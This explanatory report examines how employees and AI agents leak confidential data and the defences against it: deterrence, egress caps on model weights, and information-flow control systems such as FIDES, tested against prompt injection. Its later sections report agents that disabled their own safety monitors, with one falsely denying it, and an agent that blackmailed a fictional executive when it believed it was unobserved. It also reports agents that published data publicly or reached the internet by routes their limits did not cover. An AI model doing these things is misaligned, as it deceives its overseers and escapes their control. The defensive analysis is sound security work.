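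Cyera, a security vendor, gives the example of a start-up's browser agent that leaked confidential details of merger talks, including the rival bidder's identity. Sridhar Vembu, the chief executive of the software company Zoho, made the case public in late 2025 and said the agent had afterwards emailed him an apology. An employee's apology might suggest that the mistake won't happen again, but an agent's is no evidence of that unless the lesson is added to its instructions, saved notes or training.

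Threats may even do harm. Udinmwen (2026), in *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, reports that coding agents ran untrusted scripts twice as often when told they would be replaced if they failed. A plain instruction seems more useful. Schuett mentions an agent that slowed down only because of a one-line reminder to be careful and make sure it had permission.

Agents may still behave differently when they think someone is watching. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive in 55 per cent of runs when it stated that the situation was real, but in under 7 per cent when it stated that it was being tested. Anthropic sorted the runs by what the model wrote, so the model's belief may not have caused the difference, and the model is now old. If the effect is real, it is a poor substitute for deterrence, because the agent would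 behave worst when it believed nobody was watching.

The remaining measures don't depend on fear of punishment. The company can revoke the agent's access immediately, without notice or a hearing. It has to do this for every copy with the same weakness, whereas it can dismiss an employee for theft without acting against the others, because one employee's theft doesn't make the rest more dangerous.

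The developer can also retrain the model. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model after it took unauthorised actions. According to IT Brief, the company had told the model to report some research results only in Slack, but the model mistakenly leaked them by following a public benchmark's submission instructions. OpenAI turned such incidents into tests, and found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks, and trained the model to address this. It then brought the model back with restrictions.

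Retraining a model has an advantage over dismissing an employee because it changes every copy. But a customer can't retrain a model it rents, and can only change the agent's instructions and tools or switch to another model. Tests based on past incidents also can't reveal a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet.

Finally, the law can punish the people and companies behind the agent. When Galen Marsh took customer data from Morgan Stanley, a court gave him three years' probation and ordered him to pay $600,000, and the SEC fined the firm. If an agent had done the same by mistake, only a penalty against the firm would have been available. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case suggests how courts may treat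 an agent's mistakes, but it concerned bad advice and a few hundred dollars, so it does not settle who is liable for leaked data. Still, liability gives the operator a reason to limit what the agent can do, which threatening the agent would not.

### Personal accounts and approved tools

Employees work around AI rules much as they work around other rules. In November 2025 Sapio Research surveyed 2,000 employees of British and American companies for BlackFog, and 49 per cent said they used AI tools at work that their employer hadn't approved. Rowe, in *Risks of 'Shadow AI'*, adds that 34 per cent used free versions of company-approved tools. Schuett observes that blocked tools tend to come back into use without permission, which fits the research on compliance budgets.

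In BlackFog's survey of 400 security decision-makers a year later, by contrast, 47 per cent said their organisation had exposed sensitive data through an AI tool, and 77 per cent of those said an approved tool was involved. That comes to about 145 of the 400. BlackFog concludes that companies must control what employees put into AI tools as well as which tools they may use.

The conclusion is sensible, but the 77 per cent doesn't show that approved tools are riskier. If employees do most of their AI work in approved tools, most accidents will happen there too. "Approved tool" could also include the free version of an approved product used on a personal account, which the company may not be able to monitor. *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools* (Coker, 2026) also reports that only 48 per cent of respondents could produce any record of the types of data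 that had left through AI tools, so many answers about exposure must be partly guesswork.

BlackFog, which paid for the survey, sells software that stops data leaks. Other vendors' surveys give very different rates of exposure. *ShareGate survey says AI exposed data at 29% of firms* (Lagonsin, 2026) covers more than 850 IT and security leaders, while *AI data leaks impact 68% of organisations* (Digitalisation World) reports a 2025 survey of just over 400. The questions and respondents differed, so a buyer can conclude little more than that such incidents are common.

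### Approval prompts and standing access

Approval prompts for coding agents use up the compliance budget quickly, and users approve nearly all of them. According to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026), when Claude Code asks to run a command, users can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves the approved command in a settings file, including any password it contains, and some developers publish that file along with their code.

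InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories (shared project folders), and another 1,160 in places such as older versions of the code and saved conversations with agents. A security professional writing at ironPeak describes making the same mistake after glancing at each request for half a second. The user had skipped a safety check to save time, and that shortcut caused the leak.

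Broad standing access is also appealing because nobody has to stop and ask for permission. Docker points out that a coding agent normally runs with its user's own file permissions and credentials. Among real incidents involving AI systems, Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 59 cases of poor access controls or bypassed safeguards and 22 of exposed data or secrets. Cyera sells data security, and a collection of known incidents can't show how often such incidents happen.

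GitGuardian, also a vendor, reports that 3.2 per cent of the code changes that developers published with Claude Code's help in 2025 contained a secret, compared with 1.5 per cent of all public changes. The company warns against blaming the tool for this. People who use coding agents may be newer to programming, or may build more things that need passwords.

Letting agents publish externally is especially risky. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports that agents with this permission disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated business tasks. The security company Cyberhaven ran the test, and the simulated tasks may be harder than ordinary ones.

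### When the agent works around the obstacle

In all these cases a person took the shortcut. Agents now find workarounds on their own too, for much the same reason as the nurses with the doorframes did: something was stopping them from finishing a job.

*PixelLeak*, published in September 2026 by the security company Glow, reports more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had exposed on GitHub, a site for storing code. Some of the images showed customer billing records. The developers had asked coding agents to show colleagues screenshots of their changes. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains that GitHub's command-line tool couldn't attach pictures. A person would have dragged the picture into a browser, but the agents had no browser, so they created public repositories, put the pictures there and linked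 to them.

DLP would have struggled with this. Tools that search code for secrets read text, not images, and 93 per cent of the cases were in repositories under employees' personal usernames, which company checks don't cover. The agents produced the comparison the developers had asked for, and were neither hijacked nor disloyal. As with shadow security, the most direct remedy is to provide a private way to attach images.

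*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a second case, in which a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read entire configurations, repeatedly over ten sessions, and leaked live passwords and tokens for a personnel system. It later acknowledged the leak. TechRadar links the story to NordLayer, a security vendor, so the account may come from a company with a product to sell. The repetition still matters for deterrence, because an agent may start each session with no memory of the last, while most employees would remember a reprimand the next day. A warning helps only if someone saves it where the agent will read it, and removing the passwords from the configuration files is safer.

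In October 2026 OpenAI described two agents that had weakened the monitoring meant to catch them misbehaving. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the first, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, was fixing a testing system on 3 October. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's Slack history, and it took this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. The second, running on GPT-6 Astra, was moving a program and removed its monitor so that the program would match another version, then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

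ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet. It says this may be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents pursued their tasks too single-mindedly, but it hasn't ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring and is developing tests for one.

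The benign explanation fits the first case fairly well, because an agent that wanted to hide something would hardly need an old instruction about Slack. It fits the second less well. The agent may have removed the monitor by copying without thinking, but it had considered the question and then gave a false answer about it. The false answer could still be carelessness, since models do misreport their own work. Two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

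A company can protect itself without deciding between them. In either case, the agent shouldn't have had permission to change the monitor. OpenAI also found several other cases in which agents had launched software with monitoring switched off, so a company should independently check that the monitor works every time an agent launches or changes a program.

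## Limiting access and exits instead of recognising leaks

A company can prevent some leaks without recognising them, by limiting what an employee or agent can open and where data can go. A disabled USB port blocks every file, so a thief can't get a turbine drawing through it by disguising the drawing. But such limits also block legitimate work, and some don't stop a secret short enough to fit on one line.

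### Fewer permissions, fewer ways out

Least privilege means giving each person only the access their current job requires. If Morgan Stanley's portals had followed this rule, Galen Marsh could have taken only his own customers' data. Egress controls limit where data can go, how it can leave or how much can leave, regardless of its content. A company can disable USB ports, let computers connect only to approved destinations, or keep its most sensitive files on a separate network with no internet connection. It can also require two people to approve a risky action such as a bulk export, so that a thief needs an accomplice or a careless colleague.

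*Reducing data exfiltration by malicious insiders*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and two partners, sets out a procedure for applying these measures to each way of taking data. The company first checks whether it can prevent the action without harming its business. If it can, it blocks the action, asks what workaround employees might try, and repeats the procedure for that. If it can't, it monitors the action or, if it can't do that either, keeps records for later, and explains any remaining risk to the person responsible for it. Asking about workarounds should reveal gaps like the one at Intel, where controls allegedly blocked Luo's external drive but not a network storage device.

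Good evidence that these limits reduce theft is scarce. NCSC mostly supports them with cases in which they were missing. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior US intelligence analyst, wrote a program to download files in bulk and copied them to CDs, which staff at the base could burn on their work computers. In 2014 an employee of a British supermarket chain copied thousands of colleagues' salary details to a USB stick and published them, and the company spent £2.26 million responding to the incident. Disabling USB ports might have stopped him, but least privilege might not have, because he had legitimate access to the data.

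It is less clear whether a rule requiring a second person's approval would have stopped Edward Snowden. When his downloads from the US National Security Agency attracted attention in 2013, he persuaded colleagues that the downloads were part of his job, and the same colleagues might have approved them.

We can't tell from a collection of thefts how many thefts the limits prevented elsewhere. GE offers the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. Restricting USB drives there seems to have slowed Xiaoqing Zheng without stopping him.

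### Limits on volume

Some connections have to stay open, but a company can limit how much data goes through them. *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic* (Borders and Prakash, 2009) calls detecting sensitive data in outgoing traffic "an impossible task in the general case" and proposes measuring and limiting the maximum amount of data that could be leaked.

The method works because most of a web request is predictable. A browser repeats its version number and preferred language, returns cookies the website set, and usually asks for an address linked from an earlier page. The monitor predicts each request and counts only the differences. When a user clicks one of $n$ links on a page, it counts $\log_2 n$ bits, the most information that a choice among $n$ options can carry. A click on a page with 64 links counts as 6 bits, less than one character, although the request may be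 more than a thousand characters long.

Borders and Prakash had tested an early version on six half-hour browsing sessions in 2008, in *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP*. It discounted from 94 per cent of the outgoing bytes for web mail to 99.7 per cent for reading a blog. For social networking, the count fell from 1.4 million bytes, enough for about 195,000 card numbers, to about 15,000 bytes, enough for some 2,000. A limit at that level would stop a large database but not a short list. Borders (2009), in *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content*, a patent application for a later version, reports that a 100-kilobyte leak barely showed in a working day's raw traffic but stood out clearly after the discounting. These are the inventors' own figures, and they don't include a false-positive rate.

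The method would discount much less of an agent's traffic, because much of what an agent sends is new text, such as search queries, messages and prompts to the company that runs its model. Borders and Prakash didn't expect the method to help with email, where the writer can put anything in the body of a message.

A simple cap on volume can still protect very large files. A file of size $S$ takes time

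$$t = \frac{S}{r}$$

to leave at a maximum rate $r$. At 5 gigabytes a day, a one-terabyte file (1,000 gigabytes) takes 200 days. A 40-character password takes less than a thousandth of a second. To delay the password by 200 days, the company would have to limit the computer to one character every five days. Most of what DLP protects is closer in size to the password. For example, 10,000 customer records of a kilobyte each would leave in about three minutes.

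### Protecting model weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The weights make up an enormous amount of data, so a limit on how much data can leave is unusually well suited to protecting them.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold its model weights. The controls can block unusually heavy outgoing traffic, and Anthropic expected eventually to set the limits low enough that a thief would struggle to copy out the weights before somebody noticed. It also requires two people to authorise access to the weights and lets only approved programs run on employees' computers. The announcement includes neither the limit nor any test results. Anthropic said that setting the limits also forced it to find out what data was leaving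 its systems and why.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes much stricter rules. SL5, or Security Level 5, is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber powers. The March 2026 version, a preliminary draft, puts the weights in isolated "weight enclaves" inside a network with no outside connection. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave, so that stealing the weights would take too long even if nobody detected the attempt. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. The company must also test its defences against exfiltration, at intervals it chooses.

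The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, as the draft acknowledges. Five gigabytes is over 800 million words of English, which may be enough for a research team, but ten million users receiving 100 words each a day would exceed it. The draft suggests reducing the traffic, for example by removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave. Training one model across several sites may be infeasible under the cap, and Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question.

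The draft also covers AI research and software, which a cap protects less well because a valuable research idea may fit on a page. The draft leaves measures specific to misaligned AI to later versions, although many of its defences against spies would also make it harder for a model to copy itself out.

### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control can protect short secrets too. It labels data when an agent reads it, then uses the labels to decide where the agent may send anything afterwards. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft. Each label records who may read the data and whether it comes from a trusted source.

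Suppose Ana asks an agent to read a memo about buying Harlow Foods, look at Harlow's website, and email a briefing to her colleague Ben. Only Ana and Ben may read the memo. An attacker has planted instructions on the website for the agent to email the memo to an outside address.

1. Ana's request is trusted and contains nothing private. The agent's context, meaning everything its model has read so far, starts with the label "trusted, anyone may read".
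2. The agent opens the memo. The context's label becomes "trusted, Ana and Ben may read".
3. The agent opens the website, which anyone may read but nobody has vetted. The label becomes "untrusted, Ana and Ben may read".
4. The planted text works, and the model asks to email the memo to the attacker. A program outside the model checks the request. It allows an email if the context is trusted or if every recipient may read the data. Neither is true, so it blocks the email.
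5. The agent asks to email the briefing to Ben. The context is still untrusted, but Ben may read the memo, so the email goes out.

The rule for combining two labels is

$$(R_1, t_1) \sqcup (R_2, t_2) = (R_1 \cap R_2,\ t_1 \sqcup t_2)$$

where $R$ is the set of people who may read the data and $t$ is its trust level. Only people allowed to read both sources may read the result, and the result is untrusted if either source is.

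No step in this process required recognising the memo or the planted text. The program would still have blocked the email if the agent had summarised, translated or encrypted the memo, because the label is attached to the agent's context rather than the memo's wording. This avoids the problem that made fingerprints fail. The label also links the check made when the agent reads the original to the later check made when the recipient is known.

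The rule in step 4 is much weaker against accidental leaks. Suppose the agent never opens the website but mentions the takeover by mistake in an email to a client. Its context is trusted, so the email goes out. The company could drop the exception for trusted contexts and require every recipient to be an authorised reader. That would block the email, but somebody would have to approve every deliberate disclosure to a new person.

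After step 3, the agent also can't do much else. If Ana had asked it to book a meeting as well, the program would have refused, because the context was untrusted and the request might have come from the attacker. FIDES can avoid this by hiding the web page from the main model and giving it only a name for the page, such as "page 1". A second model with no tools reads the page and answers questions about it, and FIDES can restrict the answer to something like yes or no. Planted text can still mislead the second model, but that model can't send an email.

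CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues also published in 2025, uses a similar pair of models. The main difference, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, is that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the agent reads along the way. This rules out a request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list". A FIDES agent may read the list in full, but its context is untrusted from then on.

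### Security and lost usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks and 36 attacker goals. The agents ran on GPT-4o. The task columns show how many of the user's tasks each agent finished when not under attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
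| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, checks switched off | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every attack, but FIDES with checks finished an average of 50 per cent of tasks across the four groups, compared with 84 per cent for the ordinary agent without them. Many banking tasks failed because they required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. The drop was smaller with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, with which FIDES finished 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41 per cent.

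The zero partly results from how the researchers set up the test. They labelled a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, and a company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. It could treat all outside data as untrusted, but its agents would then finish fewer tasks.

CaMeL gave provable security on 77 per cent of the tasks in its evaluation, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a newer system, ELBA, which completed about twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL with policies enforced. It also reports that every model tested resisted all 105 attacks even with the policies switched off. AgentDojo's stock attacks have therefore become too weak to show how much enforcement adds.

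That test doesn't show that newer models can do without enforcement. CaMeL kept its two separate models in the test, so its design may explain part of the good result. Kolluri and colleagues also cite a study whose attacks easily got past 12 defences, all of which make an attack less likely to work but don't rule it out. A benchmark with fixed attacks can't measure what a persistent attacker would achieve.

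Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the usual comparison exaggerates how much usefulness is lost. An agent without information-flow control isn't safe to leave unsupervised with sensitive data, so many products make it ask a person before any action with consequences. They therefore counted how many tasks each agent could finish without asking. With the o3-mini model, an ordinary agent finished 24.3 per cent, FIDES 50.1 per cent, and their own PRUDENTIA 59.1 per cent. PRUDENTIA does better because it takes the policies into account when planning. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES across the benchmark (19.2 compared with 36.8) and finished nearly as many tasks.

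On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the model and website. PRUDENTIA blocked them all without ever asking for approval. But the agent only had very simple tasks, such as commenting on a post or upvoting it, so it never needed to act on the text of a page.

The argument is good, but the comparison is already a little dated. Coding agents now send most approval requests to an automatic reviewer, so the alternative to information-flow control is often a model that makes mistakes rather than a person. The AgentDojo results also depend on people refusing every malicious request that reaches them, which most of Anthropic's paid testers failed to do. Fewer requests may keep people more attentive, but the zero in those results does not account for human error.

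PRUDENTIA can also prompt a person to vouch for a document, so that one approval covers ten tasks listed in an email. This saves time, but an attacker can hide instructions in a document where a reader won't see them.

### Restrictions in products

Most restrictions companies could buy in 2026 are simpler than this. Many coding agents run in a sandbox with a list of approved destinations. In OpenAI's Codex, for example, a developer who turns on internet access can limit it to chosen domains and certain kinds of request. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) shows these settings with a warning label.

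OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes two problems with lists of approved sites. A trusted site may redirect the agent to an untrusted one, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. OpenAI therefore checks whether the whole address appears in an index of public web pages, compiled by a program with no access to users' conversations. An address in the index probably doesn't contain anyone's private data, so the agent may open it automatically. Otherwise the agent has to look elsewhere or the user gets a warning. In a related check, OpenAI either shows the user the information that a request would send to a third party and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

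The index protects against addresses that contain a customer's name, such as the image link in the EchoLeak attack on Copilot. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that small leaks are still possible, and that the check helps only in products whose developers have adopted it.

Lockdown Mode goes further by switching features off. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only saved copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Agent mode, Deep Research and file downloads by ChatGPT are unavailable, and answers may not display images from the web. The ShadowLeak attack hijacked the Deep Research agent, so it would not have worked with that feature off.

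Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, wrote that ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode "looks really good to me". Willison considers an agent dangerous if it combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Lockdown Mode mainly removes the way out, so planted text can still reach ChatGPT and distort an answer.

Lockdown Mode has large gaps for a company that relies on it. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the mode doesn't affect Codex's network access, and in company-managed workspaces it doesn't automatically disable connected apps, so the administrator has to decide which apps and actions are safe. Users with personal or small-business accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat, and will presumably be tempted to whenever it blocks something urgent.

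### Agents without these limits

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM researchers ran in 2025 on commercial agent products. Both products let agents run code with too many privileges, unrestricted file access and open outbound connections.

The first product was an assistant that fixed bugs in customers' code. Anyone allowed to report a bug could hide instructions in the report that the assistant would read but a person normally wouldn't. Once a developer asked the assistant to look at the bug, the researchers could take control of the machine it ran on, connect it to their own server and reach stored copies of other projects' code. The assistant could run only approved commands, but some of these could start other programs. Its developers had also treated a user's request for help as consent to "any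 and all actions performed by the agent". Existing security monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

The second product, which let customers build their own agents, didn't restrict outbound connections either. Files from one session remained in later sessions, where another customer might find them.

A rule allowing connections only to approved addresses would probably have stopped the first machine from reaching the researchers' server. Two tests by one team can't show how common these faults are, but both products came from developers with formal security reviews. Eykholt and colleagues also examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, as it stood in February 2026. Its main session ran outside the sandbox by default, usually with all the privileges of the user's account, so a hijacked agent could in principle rewrite the settings meant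 to restrain it.

### Labels that spread

Labels tend to become stricter as an agent works. Suppose it reads one document open to Ana, Ben and Carl, and another open to Ben, Carl and Dee. Then only Ben and Carl may receive anything it writes next, even if the text has nothing to do with either document. If it reads a third document open only to Carl and a different team, only Carl is left, and a fourth could leave nobody. An agent that works across departments would soon have to ask permission for almost everything.

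The simplest remedy is to start each task with an empty context. Another is to work out which documents influenced a particular message and keep only their labels. *Sightline* (2026) tests this second approach on AgentDojo. It removed more unnecessary labels than any of the seven methods it was compared with, significantly so for six of them, and no attack got past a policy that required trusted data. The results are promising, but the approach replaces a guarantee with an estimate. If the software wrongly decides that the memo didn't influence an email, the email loses the memo's label and can go to anyone.

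*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) identifies a related difficulty in deciding how finely to divide a model's context. Labelling each sentence separately would be less restrictive than using one label for the whole context, but a model mixes what it has read, so nobody can say for certain which sentence a given word of its output came from.

### Exits that have to stay open

Data can also leave through approved destinations. Borders and Prakash noted in 2008 that a thief could post secrets on Wikipedia, a site few companies would block. An agent usually has to send text to the company that runs its model. That connection is approved and encrypted, and it normally carries a lot of text.

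*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientific supercomputers that gives each of an agent's tasks its own limits on files, tools, destinations and the amount of data sent. If the agent exceeds them, the system can slow it down, suspend it or stop it. In the team's tests, these limits alone caught 75 per cent of attacks, and adding a search for known attack patterns caught the rest, with no false positives on the harmless tasks tried. The team designed the attacks itself, so the rates may be lower against other attacks.

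A limit on how much data each task can send is better than one for the whole company, since a task that normally sends 50 kilobytes does not need to send 5 gigabytes. It still can't stop an agent from leaking a password, because a password is so small. The best way to protect a password is to keep it where the agent can't read it, for example by having a separate program log in on the agent's behalf.

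### Who writes the rules

Information-flow control depends on labels, which employees often fail to apply, as Fathollahi Kalkhoran found at one company. Agents could make this worse, because somebody also has to write a policy for every tool. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that CaMeL relies on ordinary users to say which tools they trust, while FIDES relies on security experts. Most companies have few such experts, and most users have never had to think about which tools to trust.

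Some labels can be taken from records a company already has. Costa and colleagues labelled each email as readable by its sender and recipients, and a company could similarly label a document using its sharing list. But sharing lists are often too broad. If Linwei Ding's lawyers were right about how widely Google shared the files in his case, labels copied from its sharing lists would have let an agent send many of those files to a very large number of colleagues.

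Newer systems try to reduce the work. *APPA* (2026) accepts tools that nobody has labelled yet, so a company can start by labelling the most dangerous ones. *SPA* (2026), designed for agents that keep working across requests, warns that more detailed policies protect only as well as they are written. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies labels to the commands an agent runs on a computer, makes a similar point about complicated rules and adds that blocking actions without offering a way to get approval can stop harmless work. In OpenClaw, rules for the whole system, an agent, a session and a tool can all apply at once and override one another, which quickly becomes confusing.

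### Are agents easier to restrict than employees?

Agents with narrow jobs are much easier to restrict than employees. A company can give an agent that answers delivery questions access to one customer's order for one minute, and let it send information only in a reply to that customer. Restricting an employee this way would take constant work by administrators, and the employee could still remember the address or photograph the screen. The agent also doesn't get impatient with security rules, though delays may frustrate the people waiting for its answers.

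General assistants are harder to restrict, because people value them for combining private files, outside information and the ability to act. Every restriction removes something a user wanted, so the pressure for exceptions that weakened DLP will return. In the FIDES tests, agents on the safest settings completed about 40 per cent fewer tasks than an ordinary agent, though the tests used a model that is now old.

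A company should also expect an agent to test its limits while trying to finish a job, whereas an employee who finds a port disabled usually complains or gives up. OpenAI's test agents, for example, used the package service to reach the internet. The limits on an agent therefore have to run outside its control, and the company has to check the supporting services as carefully as the main exits.

Two copies of the same model may make the same mistake, so they shouldn't count as two people in a two-person approval. At least one approver should be human for a large export or a change to the agent's own permissions, and these requests should be rare enough that the person reads them.
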